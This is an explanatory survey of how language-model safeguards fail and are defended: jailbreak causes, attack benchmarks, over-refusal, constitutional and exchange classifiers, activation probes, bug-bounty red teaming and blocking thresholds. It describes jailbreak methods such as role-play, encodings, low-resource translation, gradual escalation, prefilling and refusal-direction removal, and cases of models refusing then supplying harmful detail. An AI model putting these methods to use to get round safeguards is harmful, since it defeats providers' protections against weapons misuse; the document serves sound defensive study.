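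A partial answer risks including too much. Anthropic saw a version of this in Fable 5.1, which tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose of a drug for injection, then described specifically how to inject more safely. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and Anthropic grades strictly, so some readers would consider them good advice. The same behaviour would be much harder to defend in a conversation about pathogens.

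### Two causes of failure

In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed two causes to explain why jailbreaks work. Most later work still uses this explanation.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (Wei et al., 2023) attributes some successful jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals are compatible for nearly all requests, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means disobeying an instruction or breaking an established pattern. Training discouraged both, so the model sometimes complies.

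The other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model first learns from an enormous variety of text, then learns to refuse from a much narrower set of requests. It may therefore understand a harmful request but fail to refuse it if the request takes a form missing from its refusal examples.

Wei and colleagues built attacks from these two ideas and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. An attacker who could choose among the attacks succeeded on every request in a set drawn from the developers' own red teaming. One encoding that worked on GPT-4 failed on the weaker GPT-3.5, apparently because GPT-3.5 couldn't read it. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself fix the problem, and that safety training has to be as sophisticated as the abilities it is meant to control.

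Most familiar jailbreak prompts exploit one or both causes:

- Role-play asks the model to speak as a character who wouldn't refuse, so that declining means dropping the part (competing objectives).
- Persuasion uses flattery, claimed expertise or a small earlier favour to make a refusal seem unreasonable (competing objectives).
- Unusual encodings and languages put the request into a form that the model can read but seldom met in refusal training (mismatched generalisation).
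- Gradual escalation begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one in small steps, so that each message follows naturally from the last and none resembles a blunt harmful request (both).

Later studies support the explanation. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English, but an attacker who could try several of these languages got harmful answers to 79% of the requests.

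Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes a study in which Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School, working with the psychologist Robert Cialdini, tested models from three AI companies. Meincke concluded that basic persuasion techniques can also get past a model's protections. In an earlier version of the work, on OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini, the techniques raised compliance from 33% to 72% over 28,000 conversations. The requests were fairly mild, such as asking the model to insult the user, so those percentages can't be applied to requests about weapons.

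### The first few tokens

Wei and colleagues explained which prompts work but not what safety training changes inside a model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues gave part of the answer in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared the probabilities that open-weight models assigned to each token of harmful answers before and after safety training. The probabilities differed a lot over the first few tokens and very little after that.

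Two further experiments showed how much depends on those tokens. When the researchers made a Llama 2 model without safety training begin its answers with a short refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from about 69% to about 2% with the most effective phrase. Evidently the model could already continue a refusal and mainly needed to learn to start one. The researchers then prefilled the safety-trained version's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer. It completed a harmful answer about 42% of the time, although it refused almost everything when it generated its own opening.

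This makes competing objectives more concrete. A prompt may only have to affect the opening of a long answer, rather than overcome the model's training throughout, because the model tends to continue in line with what it has already written. This also makes the removal of prefilling from newer Claude models look more sensible as a security measure, whatever Anthropic's reason was.

Developers can partly fix this weakness. When Qi and colleagues trained the model on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, prefilling succeeded less than 5% of the time. Their result for a small 2023 model doesn't show how shallow refusals are in current commercial models, which may have had similar training since. Reasoning models also work through a request before the visible answer begins.

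Even a deeper refusal leaves the knowledge in the model. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on a single direction, or pattern, in the model's internal activity. When they erased it, the models stopped refusing and lost little of their general ability. A black-box attacker can't erase this direction, but the finding is consistent with AISI's observation that universal jailbreaks get answers about as accurate as an unprotected model's.

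### Plain and disguised requests compared

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2 …*, published by Ma, Wang and colleagues in January 2026, gives the clearest evidence of how much disguising a harmful request affects commercial models' responses. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models, Qwen3-VL and Doubao 1.8. For the adversarial test, they applied 30 black-box attacks, including role-play, encodings, translation and multi-turn conversations, to each of 100 harmful requests from existing collections. An open-source safety model judged whether each response was safe and whether it was a refusal.

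The table sets those results beside the models' scores on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests.

| Model | SORRY-Bench: safe responses | Under attack: safe responses | Under attack: refusals | Requests that withstood all 30 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 54.3% | 80.8% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 60.7% | 46.4% | 66.7% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.0% | 41.2% | 59.7% | 2% |
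| Qwen3-VL | 92.3% | 33.4% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 90.5% | 31.4% | 38.5% | 0% |

Models' scores without an attack predicted their resistance to jailbreaks poorly. Qwen3-VL tied with GPT-5.2 on SORRY-Bench but scored 21 points lower under attack. Grok had by far the worst score on SORRY-Bench but the second-best under attack.

Ma and colleagues also report a broader benchmark average of 91.6% for GPT-5.2, but it includes a multiple-choice test of social bias, so SORRY-Bench is the closer comparison. SORRY-Bench still uses different requests from the adversarial test, so some of the drop may come from harder requests instead of the attacks. The last column needs more caution because it relies on the judges that came with each attack. Some of these judges only look for set refusal phrases, and one mistaken verdict out of 30 is enough to count the model as having failed on a request.

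Oddly, every model in the table has a higher refusal rate than safety rate. For GPT-5.2 the difference is 26.5 points, so at least 26.5% of its responses counted as both refusals and unsafe. Ma and colleagues mention that a response can open with a refusal and then provide harmful content, much like the Fable 5.1 answers about drugs. The automated judge may also have been too harsh on refusals that discussed the topic. Either way, a test that counts only refusals would make GPT-5.2 look considerably safer than this one did.

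Fixed templates, including role-play and DAN-style prompts, had limited success overall. The attacks that still worked on every model were conversations in which a program based each message on the model's previous reply, although these took more computing power. Luo and Han had found that simple disguises worked better than automated methods, but they tested only single prompts, on older models. Newer models seem to have learned to recognize many of the fixed disguises, but to be worse at detecting when a conversation is leading toward a harmful request.

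Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1 handles both single harmful requests and conversations of many turns. For the conversations, its policy experts described a user's persona, goals and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. In the child safety tests, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations. The second score would tend to be lower anyway, because one inappropriate response fails the whole conversation. But reviewers who read transcripts from several areas found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as a violent extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

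OpenAI and Google have replaced the models that Ma and colleagues tested, and Astra's results suggest that resistance to jailbreaks has improved since. The companies' own scores can't be used to measure the improvement, because each company writes its own prompts and grading rules.

### Refusing harmless requests

A developer could stop more jailbreaks by training the model to refuse anything that resembles one, but the model may then refuse harmless requests too, as some early models did. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote a test called XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, run with its standard safety instructions, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%.

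Current models do far better. Anthropic measures over-refusal with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, and it also tests harmful prompts. Both tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran them without its production classifiers, which also block some harmless requests.

| | Harmful requests: harmless response | Harmless requests: refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 through the API, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
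| Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, with its system prompt | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 on claude.ai, with its system prompt | 99.20% | 1.54% |

The first two rows show the effect of giving the same model more cautious instructions. If a service received a million sensitive requests, 1,000 of them harmful, adding the system prompt would, at these rates, prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 refusals of harmless requests. That trade-off is clearly worthwhile if the 49 answers concern nerve agents, but doubtful if they mostly resemble the advice on safer injection. Requests about illegal drugs accounted for most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on the API.

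Better training can improve both sides of this trade-off, however. Sonnet 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on both measures, and OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Training can keep improving both at least until the remaining cases are requests that a nurse and a poisoner could word identically. The model then needs information about the user that the prompt may not contain. One response is to vary which requests the model refuses by account, as OpenAI does for users it has flagged as high-risk.

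### Why refusals need other layers

Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. For the most serious risks, even a small failure rate is too high when attackers can retry, so OpenAI backs up the model's refusals with its other safeguards.

A new version of a model can also stop refusing requests that earlier versions refused, without any attack. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of its next flagship model in late October of that year, including one with the biological classifiers switched off. That variant rarely refused benchmark requests for help evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused with their classifiers off. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production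 safeguards had refused throughout, so the other layers would have compensated for the missing refusals on this benchmark. A provider that relied on refusals alone would have needed someone to run the right test in the three weeks before release.

Separate layers also let a provider treat customers differently. A model trained to refuse all advanced work on pathogens would refuse a vaccine laboratory, so the provider would have to train and maintain a second model for the laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) instead describes one model released under two names. The public gets it as Fable, with added biology and cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic says made the public release possible. Vetted organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply to use it as Mythos.

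## Filtering prompts and answers

When a provider retrains a model to change what it refuses, the change affects every customer. A safety classifier is separate from the model, so the provider can update it without retraining the model. The classifier only has to flag text that looks harmful, so it also avoids the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

### Rules, examples and a threshold

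*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters of the same name. The company starts with a constitution, here a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. It restricts help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals, or with producing them on a larger scale. The permitted content is important because a classifier trained only on restricted content might learn to block anything about chemistry.

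Anthropic then uses a language model without refusal training to turn the rules into examples. The model writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each, and another model removes any refusals. Anthropic varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and adds a large pool of ordinary harmless requests from contractors. Finally, it trains a language model on all of this to judge text instead of answering it.

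If Anthropic learns of a new threat, it can add a rule and generate thousands of synthetic examples without waiting for attackers to supply real ones. But a truly new kind of attack may resemble none of these examples, so they don't remove the weakness that Yin and colleagues described.

The trained classifier gives each text a score, and the provider blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones. A threshold of 0.5 might block 980 of the harmful requests, but also 2,000 harmless ones. Raising it to 0.9 might reduce those numbers to 900 and 100. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, refusals on a collection of real multi-turn conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point.

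### Separate filters for prompts and answers

The January 2025 design used an input classifier, which read the prompt before the model answered, and an output classifier, which read only the answer. The output classifier updated its score at every token, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through. Judging the finished answer would have been easier, but chat users expect to see text as the model writes it.

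Anthropic tested a prototype filter through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unprotected model's. The test showed that a filter could be very hard to beat, but this one also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai, which left open whether people would want to use a product protected by it.

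Some attackers did get partial results. Under the stricter standard, which requires as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the most successful attacker got answers to six of the ten questions across all of their reports. Sharma and colleagues used this figure in a rough model of a project with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent or equally difficult, and an attacker may already know some of the answers, so the calculation only illustrates why partial protection can still help.

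One reported attack initially seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but this turned out to be due to a software error that let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Even when a classifier correctly flags an answer, harmful text can still reach the user if the software stops the output too late.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different sets of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. This comparison probably understates the effect of refusal training. The attackers had often reworded their questions to seem innocent, which lowered the success rate even on the model with no safety training and left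 less for refusal training to catch.

Anthropic then built a more practical version to block chemical weapons content, using a smaller model and a longer list of permitted content. An accompanying post, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

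In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model with these safeguards. In one week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people got answers to all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them as people found weaknesses. However, a real attacker may have more than a week. The result suggests that these classifiers made a universal jailbreak hard to find, but not prohibitively hard.

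Later tests at Anthropic revealed a weakness in the design. Each classifier checked only one side of the conversation, so attackers could disguise harmful content or spread it out until neither side looked harmful on its own.

### Judging the answer with its prompt

An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that checks the prompt first, then the growing answer in batches of tokens. The researchers didn't need to train it specially, because their existing input classifier worked well when they showed it both sides. But a larger model now had to read every answer, which made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run.

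Anthropic paid outside red teamers to attack both designs. It defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got answers to at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Red teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

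These results favour the exchange classifier, but the counts are small. If both designs were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The stronger reason to prefer it is that it can use the connection between a prompt and an answer, which the older design could not.

### A cheap screen for most traffic

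Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with weapons, so a provider wastes computation if it runs its best classifier on all of them. A cascade avoids this by screening every exchange with a classifier that needs less computation and sending only the suspicious ones to the best classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues used a screen that cost about a third as much as the main classifier, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the main classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

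1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43,

or about 43% as much. The screen accounts for roughly 77% of that, so making the screen cheaper saves more than reducing the number of escalations. The new system as a whole cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from elsewhere, since an updated main classifier was three times cheaper even without a screen.

A cascade also makes the screen's misses more serious than its false alarms. The main classifier can clear a harmless exchange that the screen flags without the user noticing, but nothing later in the cascade will catch a harmful exchange that the screen misses. If the screen catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the main classifier catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches about 94%. Even a perfect main classifier could not raise that above 99%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the screen to flag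 the vast majority of examples from their internal red teaming, even though this meant escalating many harmless exchanges.

Red teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. No single attack in the bounty programme got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that better-equipped people would find. AISI has separately automated an attack on classifiers of this kind.

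### Reading the model's activations

Even a cheap screen has to read every exchange from the beginning. The model that it protects has already done this, and in the process has computed thousands of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers are called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that uses them to estimate the probability p that an exchange is harmful:

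p = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a probability. A total of −3 gives about 5%, 0 gives 50% and 3 gives about 95%. Training the probe finds good values for w and b and leaves the protected model unchanged.

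Filtering with a probe takes very little computation. For Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a much smaller version of Gemma as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Probes are harder to train than the formula suggests, because each label applies to a whole exchange but the probe must score every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same paragraph about the history of a toxin, but only one goes on to explain how to make it. Ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one example and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards scoring it at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so the probe could score the shared opening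 as harmless with almost no penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not in the training data. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and better than the classifier previously used as the screen. But it also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which would be a serious drawback if Anthropic used it alone.

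A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores gave the best results. This pair outperformed a pair of separate classifiers, apparently because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the same exchanges they tested them on, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, though equal weights did nearly as well.

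Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of this work, argues that attackers will also find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final answer. That may be true, but a fixed collection of past attacks can't show it because their writers weren't reacting to the probe, so live red teaming is a better test.

Academic research supports the more basic idea that jailbreaks leave detectable patterns in activations. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared jailbreak prompts with harmless ones in several small open-weight models. They found that the two kinds of prompt produced distinct patterns, including in models that had never had safety training. They then took a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed and made it skip the layers where the jailbreak pattern was strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreak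 attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Disrupting the other 6% would be unacceptable in a commercial service, so the method is more useful as evidence about activations than as a finished defence.

### The final Anthropic system

Anthropic's final design screens exchanges with a probe. When the probe's score is high enough, the service passes the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

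For a month ending on January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran this system alongside the live Claude Sonnet 4.5 service to see what it would do with real traffic (a shadow deployment). The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Costs are relative to their version of the 2025 design.

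| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused or flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

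The clearest improvement is the fall in cost. The redesign reduced refusals less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% of traffic with the original classifiers to 0.05%, but the updated version of the old design in the table already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the redesign. The final system also flagged slightly more traffic than either of the two before it. Some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so wrongful refusals should make up less than 0.05% of traffic.

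Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a universal jailbreak. A single vulnerability is too little evidence to rank this system above the other two that use exchange classifiers. But the three systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older design. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large in their favour only about one time in 20.

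The campaigns differed in ways that complicate the comparison. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, gave red teamers practice questions with marking guides, and replaced four of the eight target questions. The higher reward and practice material should have made attacks easier to find, so the later systems may be somewhat stronger than their rates indicate. The new questions could have made attacks easier or harder.

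### Filters at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's two-tier filter is also a cascade, but its screen flags sensitive topics, whereas Anthropic's flags harmful exchanges directly. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising a threat, and an attacker has to hide the whole subject to avoid the check. But a biology student's homework triggers the screen as readily as a question about weapons, so OpenAI has to run the slower model on many harmless conversations.

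OpenAI began using activation classifiers in July 2026. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it added them to Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, but not to Luna, the smallest. It trains separate classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A classifier that reads text is easier to move to a new model.

OpenAI measures its filters mainly by recall, the share of harmful examples that they catch. It reports these results for GPT-5.6:

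| | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If these figures describe the same set of conversations, the checks on prompts and answers often miss the same ones. If the two checks' misses were independent, together they would catch about 99% of the biology examples and 95% of the cybersecurity ones. But in cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised recall by less than one percentage point. Code for testing a system's defences can look much like code for attacking it, which may explain why both checks miss the same cases.

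OpenAI filled the test with difficult and borderline cases, so recall is probably higher for obviously harmful requests. However, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. OpenAI and SecureBio used different prompts and may disagree about what a model should refuse, but SecureBio's result is still a good reason not to treat 94.8% as a general measure of protection.

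OpenAI measured the effect of blocking more directly in a separate test. It used the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks with blocking off. The attack succeeded on 10.0% with blocking on, and on none after further fixes. The last result applies only to that attack. AISI found other universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours, although OpenAI had let it see the classifiers' decisions and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more like them.

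OpenAI has since improved its safeguards' ability to use information from several conversations for Astra, and it gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. This should help when no single exchange contains enough evidence to justify a block.

Google has also worked on probes for its commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier studies in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and signs of deception, often sooner and with less computation than classifiers that read text. It also discusses more complicated designs than a linear probe, including some that use attention, the mechanism language models use to weigh different parts of a text. All three companies have therefore pursued probes as a way to reduce the computation filters need. Their published results don't show whose filters work best, because they measure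 different things on different requests.

### Combining defences

Independent researchers usually can't see how commercial filters work, but they can combine published defences and test them under the same conditions. Luo and Han did this with 15 defences of three kinds. Input guards block harmful prompts, output guards check each answer along with its prompt, and prompt modifications add text such as a reminder to behave safely. They tested the defences against five attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and measured how much each one reduced the attacks' success rates.

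Guards worked much better than modifications. The best single input guard reduced attack success by an average of 79.9%, and the best single output guard by 70.8%. No modification or combination of modifications reduced it by more than 30.5%.

Adding guards helped, but less each time. PromptGuard, a very small input guard, cut attack success by 54.0% on its own. Combined with WildGuard, the best single guard, it cut attack success by 86.7%, compared with the roughly 91% expected if the two guards' mistakes had been independent. Two output guards cut it by 83.7%, and four cut it by only 87.6%. A provider would probably gain more from a different kind of check than from another guard with similar training.

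Luo and Han recommended three combinations, depending on whether a developer cares most about memory, answer quality or security. They then tested these on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a mostly different set of harmful requests. The table gives the average reduction in attack success, and the share of harmless XSTest questions that each combination blocked on the newer models.

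| Combination | Older models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless questions blocked | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two input guards | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% | None |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 7.2–8.0% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | 100% | 96.3% | 7.6–8.0% | 2.16 seconds |

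The combinations still worked on models that the researchers hadn't used to choose them. Without these defences, the newer models blocked none of the harmless XSTest questions, while the two larger combinations blocked about one in thirteen. These questions are written to sound dangerous, so the rate on everyday traffic should be much lower. The quality of ordinary answers, as judged by another language model, also fell by 8–10% in the main tests, partly because the guards blocked some harmless instructions.

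The reductions in attack success probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models but weren't designed to get past these guards. They tested only single prompts, although multi-turn conversations work better on recent models. They also left out the most advanced commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs. Anthropic's red teamers, by contrast, could study each block and change their approach, so their results are better evidence of how well a filter works against people trying to beat it.

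One advantage of these published defences over probes is that a company building an app on someone else's model can add them itself. Input and output guards need only the text, while a probe needs the model's internals, which a company with black-box access can't see.

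## Choosing how much to block

A provider has to choose a threshold for any classifier it uses. A better classifier makes the choice easier, but any threshold will miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 10 of them malicious, and its filter catches 9 of those 10. Suppose also that the filter flags 0.05% of all exchanges, as Anthropic's final system did in its trial on real traffic. Of the 5,000 flagged exchanges, 9 would be malicious (about 1 in 550) and 4,991 would be false positives.

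The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = recall × base rate / flag rate,

where the base rate is the share of all exchanges that are malicious. Here it gives 0.9 × 0.000001 / 0.0005 = 0.0018, or 0.18%.

This filter is good, since an exchange it flags is 1,800 times as likely to be malicious as an average one. Most of its flags are wrong only because malicious exchanges are so rare. If 1,000 of the 10 million exchanges were malicious and the filter caught 900 of them while flagging the same share of exchanges, 18% of its flags would be correct. Providers can't directly measure the share of exchanges that are malicious, because they don't learn about the attackers they miss.

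How reliable a flag needs to be depends on what the provider does with it. Withholding one answer from each of 4,991 innocent people may be acceptable if the 9 malicious requests are dangerous enough. Banning all 5,000 accounts would be much harder to defend. Reviewing every flag by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 400 hours.

When attacks are rarer in real use than in a test, lowering the threshold blocks more harmless requests for each extra attack it catches. In the earlier example, lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 caught 80 more of 1,000 harmful requests and blocked 1,900 more of 100,000 harmless ones, or about 24 harmless requests for each extra harmful one. About 1 in 100 of those test requests was harmful. At the same rates, a service with 10 malicious exchanges in 10 million would catch 0.8 more of them on average and block 190,000 more harmless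 ones, or nearly 240,000 for each extra malicious exchange.

### What a mistake costs

Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm from answering a harmful request, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does more good than harm when pH > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + H).

If H is 100,000 times C, the provider should block any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. It would then knowingly block some requests that are more than 99.99% likely to be harmless. If H were more than a million times C, then under the formula the provider should block even an average exchange in the example above, and it would do better not to offer the service at all.

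Nobody can reliably estimate H for a biological attack, so a company can't use the formula to set the threshold. The formula does show why a company might reasonably block far more in biology than in other subjects, even if its classifiers were equally accurate in all of them.

Falling back to an older, weaker model instead of refusing gives a provider a reason to block more requests, as long as the older model is much less useful to an attacker. Someone whose harmless question goes to the older model usually still gets a useful answer, so C is smaller than it would be for a refusal. H becomes the extra harm an attacker could do with the stronger model's answer compared with the weaker one's. If fallback cuts C to a tenth and barely changes H, the provider should also block requests that are ten times less likely to be harmful.

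### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic followed roughly this reasoning when it set the safety margin for Claude Fable 5. It chose to block far more requests that were probably harmless than in any of its earlier launches.

A margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose dangerous requests normally score at least 0.8 and a disguise lowers a request's score by 0.4. A threshold of 0.7 would let the disguised request through, but a threshold of 0.3 would still block it, because it scores at least 0.4. The disguise still works on requests that would have scored just above 0.3, but this is only a minor jailbreak because those requests are much less dangerous.

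In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Typical tasks | Policy for Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other public models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
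| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing known bugs, analysing logs, studying malware, translating code into safer languages | Allow; any blocks are false positives |

Prohibited tasks help attackers far more than defenders, although defenders perform some of them. High-risk tasks are everyday work for security professionals. Whether they are legitimate depends on who is doing the work and who authorised it, and a classifier can't determine either from the text.

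The rule about vulnerabilities is also hard to apply because it depends on what other companies' models can find, so the boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. And a request to review a file looks the same whether the flaw in it is obvious or subtle.

Fable 5.1, released in September, uses a simpler rule. Anthropic lets it look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, which computers run. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. The rule will wrongly block someone checking an old program whose source code has been lost, but a classifier can at least distinguish the two kinds of file.

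### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic was stricter still about biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked and sent to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reasons. Company tests found that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone trying to build a weapon. Legitimate and dangerous work also overlap. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

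Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release by weeks or months. Releasing the model with the broad classifier instead let people who wanted help with programming or writing use it immediately. At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely with the user's work. A biologist could expect fallbacks in most working sessions and a novelist in almost none.

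In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Over several weeks it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. People can now ask Fable 5 to explain laboratory results or symptoms, and doctors get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Claude Opus 5.

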